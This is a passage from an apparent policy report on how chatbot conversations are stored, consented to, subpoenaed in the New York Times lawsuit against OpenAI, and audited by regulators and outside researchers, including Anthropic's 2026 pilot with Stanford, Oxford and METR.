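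During the investigation, OpenAI adopted a formal retention policy and a schedule for user data. It also agreed to lock away old training datasets and use them only to check past research. The federal commissioner accepted this and declared the retention complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved." Quebec's regulator concluded that OpenAI still violated the province's law. In its view, OpenAI has to tell users when it collects their data that it may keep the data for developing later models and as a historical reference, and giving them the retention period if they ask isn't enough. Since OpenAI hadn't told users this, the regulator recommended that OpenAI anonymise the data after fulfilling the original purpose.

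Quebec's objection matters for safety research because "improving safety" could justify keeping almost anything. A developer that wants to store chats so it can test future models by replaying them would be safer telling users exactly that. OpenAI disagreed with most of the investigation's findings but promised quarterly reports until it had met its commitments.

### The New York Times orders

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission to build ChatGPT. ChatGPT's replies became evidence because they might show how often it reproduced the newspaper's work. In January 2025, the Times and other news organisations objected that OpenAI was deleting some of these replies.

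Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected to a blanket order, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May, it still hadn't told her whether it would preserve those chats without an order. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

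The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API traffic. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or businesses with zero data retention agreements. OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who left the order in place on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein thought it reasonable to infer that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That is plausible for some users, but the order also preserved chats that people had deleted because they were about an illness or a divorce.

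The order also put OpenAI in a difficult position in Europe. The GDPR's exception to erasure for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or national law, so OpenAI couldn't rely on it solely because of an order from New York. It might have relied on the exception for legal claims instead. OpenAI challenged the order but said it was complying in the meantime because it had to follow the law.

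OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In an October update, OpenAI said it would still store a limited set of user data from April to September 2025 that the Times wanted it to keep. Only a small legal and security team can open this data. OpenAI no longer has to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, but if a user elsewhere deleted a chat in June 2025, expecting it to be gone by July, OpenAI may still have a copy.

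Meanwhile, the two sides were arguing about which chats OpenAI had to hand over. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times first asked for 1.4 billion conversations. The dispute then narrowed to a sample of 20 million, and OpenAI spent two and a half months removing identifying details from it. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered the company to produce the whole sample in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why removing those details, together with the court's existing protective order, wasn't enough to protect users. She also cited a California case in which music publishers had obtained a sample of 5 million records from Anthropic.

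OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and she refused on 2 December because it had raised no new facts (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). After Stein upheld her orders in January 2026, OpenAI complied. It says it set up access controls to stop the Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant to the case.

Wang's November order calls the logs both "anonymized" and "de-identified," but these terms mean different things under European law. OpenAI tried to mask names and other private information, which should have removed many clues. Still, a reader could probably recognise some people among 20 million conversations, and one recognisable person would be enough for the whole set to fail the EDPB's criteria. Users' privacy therefore depends heavily on the court's limits on who can read the logs and what they can do with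 them.

The order of 9 March 2026 was larger, covering 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law reported that these logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop its models from reproducing copyrighted books and articles. They are therefore more likely than later logs to contain copied text. Wang said she would explain her reasoning in a later opinion, and she postponed deciding whether to penalise OpenAI.

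In July, the news organisations asked for penalties again. They allege that OpenAI hid datasets and ChatGPT logs that could show how the system used their articles (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The plaintiffs also accuse the company of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*).

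By early November 2026, the court had not yet ruled on whether OpenAI's use of the articles was lawful "fair use" (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). OpenAI's timeline of the case runs to 30 October and lists neither a decision on the July request nor what happened to the 88 million logs, but OpenAI chooses what to include.

### Any stored log can become evidence

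A court can order a developer to keep chats it promised to delete. The users whose chats OpenAI had to preserve were not parties to the lawsuit, and most had probably never asked ChatGPT for a newspaper article. Courts do weigh privacy against relevance, and the Times received far fewer chats than it first requested, but users can't know in advance what a judge will consider relevant.

The retention period largely determines how many chats a court can order a company to hand over. With steady traffic, a company that keeps every chat for five years has about 60 times as many as one that keeps them for 30 days. To limit what it might have to hand over, a company has to choose a short period before a lawsuit begins and apply it consistently, because deleting logs afterward could lead to penalties for destroying evidence. The May 2025 order didn't affect chats under zero data retention agreements,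 because OpenAI had never stored them.

A developer can also delete the chats and keep only anonymous clusters and counts for years. If a court obtained those statistics, it would learn little about any individual. But the developer couldn't go back to the old conversations with new questions. If landlords began using its assistant to choose whom to evict and the developer found out a year later, it could count the new cases but might never learn how many it had missed.

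## Have users agreed to have their conversations studied?

People who use ChatGPT or Claude have accepted terms that let OpenAI or Anthropic study their conversations, and for most users that is the only agreement they have given. Both companies let users opt out of having their chats used to train models, but neither advertises a similar option for safety monitoring or aggregate research.

### Four uses under one set of terms

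The island vet asks about her lupus drugs only to get an answer, and the company needs her message to give one. But it may also scan the message for rule-breaking, count it in a study of what people ask about medicines, and use it to train a later model. The table shows which of these uses people on personal plans can refuse.

| Use | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the user | No | No |
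| Safety monitoring | No | No |
| Aggregate research | No separate switch, though some studies leave out people who refused training | No separate switch, though some studies leave out people who refused training |
| Model training | Yes, for new chats, unless the user gives feedback on one | Yes, unless the user gives feedback on a chat or software flags it |

Staff can still read the chats of users who opt out of training. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to open chats to investigate abuse, help a user, handle legal matters or improve its models, and opting out removes only the last reason. Temporary chats aren't used for training either, but OpenAI may keep a copy for safety. The company's help page asks people not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed or used, but the vet can't follow that advice and still get a useful answer.

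The training switch has exceptions that are easy to miss. Even if someone has opted out, rating a reply with a thumbs up or down can send the whole conversation to training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule and adds that the company may use flagged chats to train the models that enforce its policies. If classifiers wrongly flag 1% of harmless chats, as in the first section's example, someone who opted out and had 300 harmless chats in a year could expect about three to be available for that training.

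Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic relies on its privacy policy for aggregate research. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* lists Clio's protections but no way to opt out. In the 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic sampled coding sessions only from people who allowed training. Anthropic mentions no such limit for the roughly 500,000 Claude.ai chats that the Stanford and Oxford teams studied, so these may have included chats from people who had refused training.

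The GDPR also lets Europeans object to any use of their data that rests on a company's legitimate interests. The company then has to stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. But people can object only to a study they know about, and Anthropic announced the pilot after it had collected the results.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* said the company would not train on users' chats unless they opted in, reported a chat themselves or had one flagged for safety review. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that users on the Free, Pro and Max plans would instead choose whether to allow training. New users would choose at sign-up. Existing users would see a pop-up and have to choose by 8 October 2025 if they wanted to keep using Claude. The change applied only to new or resumed chats and excluded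 business, government, education and API customers.

The pop-up's design favoured training. According to a news report reposted on TechYes, it had a large black "Accept" button and, below it in smaller print, a training switch that was already on. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, called this a move from opt-in to opt-out. Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, also described training as the default.

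Anthropic accurately called it a choice, since users had to make a selection to continue. But a person who clicked "Accept" without reading the small print had selected training. Anthropic later wrote that the coding users in its pilot had "opted in," so those users could include people who had never touched the switch.

The same switch controls how long Anthropic keeps chats, which is up to five years if the user allows training and 30 days if not. Someone who doesn't mind training but wants old chats gone has to delete them by hand. Anthropic also told users that allowing training would make its systems better at detecting harmful content and less likely to flag harmless chats. A user who wants to help with that also has to let Anthropic use their chats to train Claude's other skills.

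Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* calls the changes of January 2026 minor. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 matters more for research. According to a comparison by ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, the January policy let Anthropic use personal data to "conduct research, including training our models." The July policy adds research on "the societal impacts of AI" and says Anthropic may publish "aggregated, de-identified, or anonymized findings." This permits more than Anthropic's threat model for the pilot, in which the goal is anonymous data. Anthropic's own summary of the July changes mentions people who take part in surveys and interviews but leaves out both additions.

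The clearer wording also came after April and May, when the pilot sampled its conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a study by Oxford researchers of how Claude's users feel during their chats. The words "conduct research" may have been enough legally, but few people who read them in April would have guessed that they covered such a study.

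### What users expect

Whether people object to a use of their data depends on more than how private the data are. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. These norms cover what the information is, whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, and on what conditions. The vet's doctor can tell a pharmacist about her lupus, because patients expect that, but it would be wrong to tell the farmers who hire her.

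Chatbots are too new to have settled norms. The vet might think of her chatbot as a doctor, a search engine or a diary, and she would expect different things from each.

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used this theory to survey 300 American ChatGPT users. Of these, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents rated the conversations as more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than texts and phone calls. Even so, 47% had asked ChatGPT about health and 35% about their finances.

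Before answering those questions, each person read 30 short scenarios in which someone had shared their ChatGPT conversations. Seven details varied at random, including the recipient, the purpose and whether the user had consented. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the use was appropriate and that it would concern them. The table shows how much some of the details changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks effects the researchers considered statistically significant.

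| Change to the scenario | Appropriate | Concerning |
|---|---|---|
| The user was not told, instead of being asked in advance | −4.2* | +2.4* |
| The user was told, instead of being asked in advance | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Identifying details were left in | −2.0* | +2.3* |
| The conversations were not anonymised | −1.4* | +1.1 |
| The purpose was studying AI's risks to society, instead of improving the user's experience | +0.4 | 0.0 |
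| The purpose was personalised advertising, instead of improving the user's experience | −0.7 | +0.1 |

Neither the purpose nor the recipient made a clear difference to the rating, even when the recipient was a hospital, a technology company or a university researcher. Telling people that the purpose was to study AI's risks probably raised the rating by no more than about 2.5 points, allowing for chance. So a developer can't assume that users will approve of a study just because it is about safety.

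Tran and colleagues emphasise that consent and the removal of personal details mattered, but the effects were small. In the baseline scenario, a hospital received the data to improve the user's experience with AI, the user had consented, the data were anonymised, and identifying details were removed. The model's predicted rating for this scenario was 41, below the neutral point of 50. Removing all three protections lowered it to about 34. So consent made sharing less objectionable, but it didn't make the average person approve of it.

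The survey is only indirect evidence about aggregate research, because every scenario involved sharing the conversations themselves. None described a system like Clio, which releases only descriptions of groups. People rating 30 similar paragraphs may also have stopped noticing the details, which would help explain why they rated advertising no worse than fighting terrorism. In another part of the survey, people were fairly willing to let a chatbot use their chat history to personalize its answers, averaging 63 out of 100. That fits Nissenbaum's theory, because the information would stay in the setting where they had shared it.

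### What the Canadian regulators concluded

The joint Canadian investigation of OpenAI, published in May 2026, also examined whether users had consented to training on their chats. OpenAI argued that it could rely on implied consent, which a company infers from the circumstances without asking. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators disagreed. Under their guidelines, a company generally needs express consent if the information is sensitive, if people wouldn't reasonably expect the use, or if the use carries a real risk of significant harm.

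GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met the first two conditions, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. OpenAI's filters could leave sensitive information in the chats, and many users probably didn't know that their chats might train a model or that human trainers might read them. The regulators accepted that training on chats was a legitimate purpose with proportionate benefits, but objected to how OpenAI had obtained permission.

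Quebec's regulator, applying a different law, decided that OpenAI had adequately informed people with an account or the mobile app, but not those using the free website. It also held that the training setting should have been off by default. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* describes data sharing as on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans.

OpenAI maintained that it had mostly complied with the law but promised to explain itself better. Within three months, it would show people using ChatGPT without an account a notice before their first message. The notice would state that OpenAI might review their chats and train on them, and advise against sharing sensitive information. The company also published a blog post for Canadians after what its spokesperson, quoted by paNOW, called "a collaborative process with the commissioners."

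The regulators differed on whether this was enough. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* lists the federal complaint as conditionally resolved, partly because the public now knows more about how companies train AI. Quebec's regulator considers the consent issue unresolved. The regulators in British Columbia and Alberta also left their cases unresolved, but over the text OpenAI had collected from websites rather than users' chats.

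These findings are about training, so they don't settle whether a company needs consent for aggregate research, which carries less risk for each user. British Columbia's law suggests one possible answer. Among other routes, it lets a company treat silence as consent if it gives people an understandable notice and a reasonable chance to decline, and if the use is reasonable given how sensitive the data are. A research program that users can't decline would not qualify under that rule, however good its privacy protections.

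### Who should be able to refuse?

Accepting a long policy is weak evidence that someone agrees with everything in it. The full report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada cites studies showing that most people don't read such policies or have trouble understanding them. It also notes that, under Canadian case law, consent can be invalid if people didn't know they could opt out. But the American survey suggests that a company may not have to ask permission each time to meet users' expectations. People rated being told about as highly as being asked, and their ratings clearly dropped only when they weren't told. Most people won't learn anything from a sentence deep in a privacy policy, though, so the company would need a notice that people actually see.

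Safety monitoring has the strongest case for not letting users opt out, because scammers writing fake bank messages and people running networks of fake accounts, like those Clio helped find, would opt out immediately. This justifies scanning chats and investigating serious flags, but not every later use of a flagged chat. If a reviewer decides that a novelist's violent scene is harmless, the company can stop using her chat without helping scammers avoid detection.

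The argument is also weaker for aggregate research. A fraudster who opts out of a study of how people use Claude is still subject to monitoring. The better reason to limit opt-outs from research is that they distort the results. Suppose 10% of users discuss their mental health with a chatbot. If 40% of them allow research, compared with 80% of everyone else, the share among the people studied is

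(10% × 40%) / (10% × 40% + 90% × 80%) ≈ 5.3%

or about half the true figure. A larger sample would give the same wrong answer more precisely. Researchers can adjust for things they know about everyone, such as country or subscription plan, but not for a private reason that made people leave.

How much this matters depends on how many people refuse. Suppose 10% of users opt out, and 5% of those who remain discuss their mental health. The share among all users could then be anywhere from 4.5%, if nobody who opted out discusses it, to 14.5%, if everyone who opted out does. If instead only 10% of users opt in, and 5% of them discuss their mental health, the share among all users could be anywhere from 0.5% to 90.5%.

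A separate switch for research could reasonably be on by default, with a prominent notice and a published count of how many people turn it off. A default that relies on inattention is hard to defend as consent, but it is more acceptable for a study that reports only on large groups than for training, which can involve human readers and five years of storage. For training, a pop-up with neither option preselected would give much better evidence of what people want, though companies would probably get less data.

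### Asking people for their conversations

Researchers can also ask people directly, for example with a prompt at the end of a chat such as "May we include this conversation in a study of health questions?" The vet would know what she had written and what the study was for, so her agreement would mean more than a setting she chose a year earlier. But the prompt would miss people who had already closed the window, and it would be insensitive to show it to someone who had just described suicidal thoughts. Asking before the chat avoids these problems but may change what people write. WildChat's users agreed twice before they began, and they still weren't typical of chatbot users.

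The thumbs up and down buttons already work a little like such a prompt, because a click can release the whole conversation. But they are a poor form of consent, since a person who clicks thumbs down probably means only that the answer was bad.

People can also donate conversations they have already had. Outside researchers can then read the full text, which Clio never allows. Donors can leave out anything they want to keep private, so donated collections will tend to lack shameful and criminal conversations. Donors can also reveal other people's secrets. For example, a landlord might donate a chat that contains his tenants' letters. Tran and colleagues mention ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that was withdrawn because it contained social security numbers and other identifying details. People who press a share button may also not understand who will be able to read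 the chat. Tran and colleagues describe how Google's search engine listed ChatGPT conversations that people had shared by mistake, exposing passport numbers and medical records.

Researchers who pay participants can choose whom to recruit, such as older people or those who rarely use chatbots, and can ask what happened after a chat ended. But each conversation costs more, and people who know that someone is watching may behave better. In Tran and colleagues' survey of an online panel, participants reported much less sexual role-play, creative writing and programming than studies of actual conversations had found. Who joined the panel may explain some of the gap, but participants probably also left out uses they preferred not to mention.

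Anthropic Interviewer is a tool that has Claude interview Anthropic's users about their experience, instead of drawing on their chats. Anthropic has used it with 81,000 people around the world. An interview can reveal why someone used Claude and whether the advice worked, which chat logs don't reliably show.

Participants know they are in a study. Under the terms for sessions since 23 March 2026, Anthropic will publish or share their responses according to choices they make during the session. The terms also allow Anthropic to combine the answers with aggregated summaries of the person's use of Claude, compare their answers across several studies, and send flagged interviews to its Trust & Safety team. Someone who agrees to talk about their job may not realise they are also agreeing to these uses. Publishing the answers also has risks, since outsiders have linked some of the redacted interviews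 from 2025 to particular scientists.

The tool runs only on personal plans, so it misses people whose employer provides Claude. It also misses people who are too busy or wary to take part. Even a sample of 81,000 volunteers can't correct for the people missing from it. For example, a landlord who used Claude to choose which tenant to evict could explain what he did next, but he has little reason to volunteer.

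## What can regulators and outside researchers check without reading the conversations?

A landlord who used a chatbot to choose whom to evict probably won't volunteer for an interview, but he may still appear in the chatbot company's statistics. Outsiders have to decide whether to believe those statistics. Auditors usually test a figure by tracing it to real events. To check a shop's sales, for example, an accountant picks some and asks for the receipts. The equivalent records for a chatbot are the conversations, but data protection principles push companies to delete those and keep only totals.

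Outsiders can check a company's questions, definitions and arithmetic without reading the conversations, and they can test its software on their own examples. They can't easily tell whether the company labelled real conversations correctly or counted all of them.

### One question and four kinds of evidence

Suppose a regulator asks a company how often its chatbot encouraged self-harm in March, when the chatbot had 100 million conversations. The company's software finds 100,000 conversations about self-harm and labels 200 of them as conversations in which the chatbot encouraged it, so the company reports a rate of two per million.

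| Evidence | What it could prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Published rate | What the company claims, which it may have to answer for later | What the company counts as encouragement, and everything else behind the figure |
| Cluster table | That the software found a recurring problem of some kind | How common the problem is, and whether there are rarer ones |
| Supervised query, where the regulator writes the question and watches the company run it | That the company didn't choose a flattering question | Whether the labels are right and the logs complete |
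| Sample of raw chats | How often the labels are wrong | Whether the company drew the sample from all its logs |

The company's definition of a harmful reply could by itself change the published rate a lot. If the company counts only replies that explain how to hurt oneself, it will leave out a reply that tells someone their family would be better off without them.

A cluster table might include a cluster titled "Validate users' plans to self-harm," but Anthropic warns that the names of such clusters "cannot be used to make strong claims about the prevalence" of harms.

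Only the raw chats would show whether the labels are right, and even then the regulator has to choose them carefully. A random sample of 10,000 conversations from March would probably contain none of the 200. Suppose clinicians working for the regulator instead read all 200, plus 2,000 picked at random from the other 99,800 conversations about self-harm. They decide that the chatbot really did encourage self-harm in 150 of the first group and in 4 of the second. The estimated total is

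150 + (4 / 2,000) × 99,800 ≈ 350

or 75% more than the company reported. Because 4 is such a small number, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 200 to 660, so the company's figure might still be roughly right. The estimate also leaves out any conversation that the software didn't recognise as being about self-harm. To get even this far, the clinicians had to read 2,200 private conversations, most of which contained no misconduct by the chatbot.

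If the regulator asked in July and the company deleted chats after 30 days, there would be nothing left to sample. To prepare for this, a company could set aside the 200 labelled conversations and a random 2,000 others when it calculates the rate, and restrict access to them until an auditor has finished. That is far fewer than 100 million conversations, but they are all about self-harm, so the company would need a sound legal basis for keeping them and a firm deletion date.

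### What the law makes companies report

No major law in Europe or California requires the figure in this example. The table shows what the main laws require. The California entries describe the laws as the governor signed them in 2025.

| Law | When the duties apply | What companies have to provide | Could it reach conversations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 for most uses | Monitoring after release, reports of serious incidents, automatic logs kept for at least six months | Yes, if the logs contain them |
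| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | Reports of serious incidents | Possibly, during an investigation |
| EU Digital Services Act | By January 2027 for ChatGPT | Risk assessments, independent audits, data for approved researchers | Possibly |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Reports of critical safety incidents | Only as part of an incident |
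| California's SB 243 | Since January 2026, with yearly reports from July 2027 | A count of referrals to crisis services and a description of safeguards | Not through the reports |

The AI Act's logging rules cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because people confide in it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and gave businesses more time to comply. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III now start on 2 December 2027.

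The rules for the most capable general-purpose models kept their original dates. Developers of these models must report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to someone's health, to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendments also expanded the office's enforcement role.

A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds reporting deadlines. A company has 10 days to make a first report after learning that its model was involved in a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health. It keeps the records for five years. For monitoring after release, the code suggests methods such as user feedback and privacy-preserving logging, so a company could rely largely on aggregate data. But a report about a death would make little sense without some account of what the chatbot told the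 person.

However, incident reports can't replace measurements of how often a harm occurs. A company could report every death it hears about and still not know how often its chatbot encourages self-harm, since most such conversations go unnoticed.

SB 53 is even less relevant to the regulator's question. It covers developers of the most powerful models and is mainly about catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. Developers must report critical incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. A chatbot encouraging one person to self-harm wouldn't normally count as a critical incident.

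SB 243 is the closest match. It requires operators of companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs over many conversations, to have a protocol for dealing with suicidal users. From July 2027, operators will also have to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year. But this counts how often the chatbot did something helpful, and the number could double because more users were in distress, because detection improved, or because the chatbot had started showing a helpline number to everyone who sounded sad. The reports can't contain personal information, but the law also lets injured users sue, and a court could then order the company to produce conversations.

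### Can researchers demand ChatGPT conversations in Europe?

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives outside researchers a legal right to data from the largest services. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission brought ChatGPT under these rules by designating it a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing risks to users' mental well-being.

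It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) designation covers. Euronews (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can answer queries, including by searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million Europeans who use its search function are only part of its audience, and that many chats involve no search. They note that the Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its private messages. They also see a case for treating ChatGPT's chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but this question remains unsettled.

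Researchers can get data in two ways, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) by Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator in Ireland, where OpenAI's European company is based. The first is for publicly accessible data, which is useful for studying Reddit posts but reveals little about private chats. The second lets approved researchers request data that a company doesn't publish. It has been open since 29 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025).

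The second route works roughly as follows, under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025):

1. The researchers apply to a national regulator. They have to show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, and need this particular data to study a systemic risk in the EU.
2. If they want personal data, they also have to name a legal basis under the GDPR and assess the privacy risks.
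3. The regulator in the company's home country checks the application, decides how the researchers may see the data, and sends the company a formal request.
4. The company can ask for changes, for example because the data don't exist. Commercial interests don't automatically justify a refusal, but they can justify tighter security.

The regulation's examples of data that researchers might request include individual users' engagement histories, results of product experiments and archives of moderated content. It doesn't mention chatbot conversations, but says the kinds of data may change. It also says it meets the GDPR's public-interest exemption for sensitive data, so researchers wouldn't be barred from requesting chats about self-harm just because they are health data.

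Researchers who design their request well might not need the chats. The regulation requires companies to supply supporting documents such as codebooks and changelogs, which record how a system labels things and when that changed. With these, a researcher could see whether the self-harm rate fell in the same week that the company introduced a new classifier.

The process is demanding for researchers. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* says that the regulator expects many applications and that high-risk uses of personal data require a formal impact assessment. Nobody has been able to use the process for ChatGPT yet, because OpenAI's duties don't begin until January.

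### How Anthropic's pilot worked

Voluntary access came sooner, through Anthropic's 2026 pilot with Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic started the partnerships in February and published the results on 26 August.

Each group proposed its own research questions, and Anthropic's staff helped turn them into facets that Clio could run. The groups tried their facets on WildChat and could revise them one last time before Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions. Anthropic then drew the samples, ran Clio on its own servers and read every open-ended cluster before sharing the results. The researchers had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a first draft.

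The contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the drafts described Clio but had no say over the findings. The table shows how much of the open-ended data it altered or withheld.

| Group | Conversations | Clusters altered or removed | Conversations in those clusters |
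|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | 3.33%, plus one whole facet | 3.85% |
| METR | About 250,000 from Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

These shares are small, but they matter more to a safety researcher than to an economist, because the withheld clusters were the ones about getting around Claude's safeguards. The Stanford paper, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), instead says that Anthropic removed conversations that "did not comply with their usage policies," which wrongly suggests that the data contain no misuse.

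Anthropic says the pilot was slow by its usual standards and took a lot of staff time. Its own researchers usually refine their questions many times over several weeks. Outsiders couldn't do that, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

### What the Stanford team found

Shao and colleagues studied 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. They wrote 17 facets, including how serious a task was, who was in charge and what went wrong. They received 891 clusters, with the size of each and tables showing how the facets overlapped.

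A model placed each task in one of four tiers of seriousness, based on whether a mistake could be undone, who would see the result and how much damage it could do. Of the conversations it could assess, 20% were ephemeral, 24% operational, 44% consequential and 12% high-stakes. The paper's headline figure of 56% combines the last two tiers, but it excludes the 34% of all conversations that contained no real task. Consequential or high-stakes work therefore made up only about 37% of all conversations. In legal and financial guidance, about 24% of tasks were high-stakes.

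The user led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations, while Claude did most of the work alone in 18%. That share was 59% for conversations about making slide decks but only 5% for those about personal medical questions. People copied Claude's answers without changes less often as the stakes rose, from 21% for ephemeral tasks to 13% for high-stakes ones.

The share of people who substantially reworked Claude's answers rose to 60% for consequential tasks but fell to 52% for high-stakes ones, where more people simply tried to understand the answer. Shao and colleagues suggest that human oversight may weaken "precisely where it matters most." That is one possible reading, but someone with a serious legal problem may be wise to understand the advice before changing it, and a chat log doesn't record what they did next.

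About half of the conversations (49.7%) contained friction, meaning anything that slowed the user down. This measure is much broader than an error rate because it includes vague requests and clarifying questions. The model caused the friction in 38.6% of these cases, the user in 19.4%, and both in 42.0%. Challenging Claude's reasoning was among the most effective responses, with a productive outcome 81.5% of the time.

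The team checked these labels only lightly. For each facet, they labelled 10 WildChat conversations by hand and compared the results with Claude Haiku 4.5's labels, which matched 56% of the time. They then rewrote the prompts until all the labels matched. Even on new conversations, a score of 10 out of 10 would be compatible with a true accuracy of only about 70%. The team had used these conversations to fix the prompts, so the real accuracy could be even lower.

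The team also ran the facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations and measured how evenly the labels were spread:

H_norm = H / log K

Here H is the entropy of the labels, a measure of how varied they are, and K is the number of possible labels. A score of 0 means every conversation got the same label, and 1 means all labels were equally common. Task seriousness scored 0.75. This shows that the facet separates conversations into different groups, but not that it puts them in the right ones, since a model that chose labels at random would score close to 1.

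The broad findings may well be right despite these problems. The labels would have to be wrong very often, and mostly in the same direction, for the true share of human-led conversations to be below half instead of 72%. The smaller differences are less certain, including the fall from 60% to 52% on which the warning about oversight is based.

### Early results from Oxford and METR

When Anthropic published its account in August, the other two groups were still writing up their work. In the Oxford team's early results on how people feel while using Claude, users were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. These are associations, so a cheerful user might make Claude warmer rather than the reverse. The same model also judged both sides of the conversation, so its judgment of one could have influenced its judgment of the other.

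METR is studying how much time coding agents save. It asked Claude to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI and compared this with how long the task actually took. The sampling period included the release of a new Claude model, and newer models appeared to save considerably more time. METR also tested the estimates on tasks from an earlier study in which developers' real times were known, and found that the estimates correlated with those times. The correlation shows that Claude can tell long tasks from short ones, but Claude could still overestimate all of them by 50%.

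METR could check more in an earlier study of its own staff because it could read the transcripts. For that study, METR (2026) had to distinguish messages a person had typed from those a program had generated. It looked at 100 messages labelled as human from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes, which suggests an error rate below about 3% for that user. The check took little effort, but nobody outside Anthropic could do the same for the pilot's 250,000 coding sessions.

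### How independent were the studies?

The researchers chose their own questions and wrote their own conclusions, but everything they knew about the conversations came from Anthropic. The company chose partners it already knew and trusted, drew the samples, ran its own software and paid for the runs. A Claude model also judged how Claude had behaved. If Anthropic had left out an embarrassing category of conversations before drawing the sample, the researchers could not have noticed.

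There is no sign that it did, and Anthropic has reasonable answers to some of these concerns. It says it picked groups that had expertise it lacked and could cope with the problems of a pilot. It also says that it didn't steer questions away from results that might look bad, that it told researchers which clusters it had altered and why, and that the contracts explicitly allow inconvenient findings. Unflattering results count as legitimate research under its privacy rules, so it would be awkward for Anthropic to suppress one on privacy grounds. It withheld the raw chats to protect users, who had never agreed to let academics read them.

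Anthropic also published the exact data its partners received. Outsiders can therefore reanalyse the clusters and check how the papers used them, but they can't check how the conversations were turned into clusters.

This is good enough for research on how people use AI, where Anthropic has little reason to prefer one answer and other studies can test the results. It is much weaker as an audit, because an auditor has to consider that a company might be hiding something, and the pilot's safeguards depend on Anthropic being honest.

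OpenAI worked with outsiders on usage data before Anthropic did. It studied emotional uses of ChatGPT with the MIT Media Lab by linking users' survey answers to features of their conversations. The MIT team also ran a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 participants.

### Secure rooms and outside auditors

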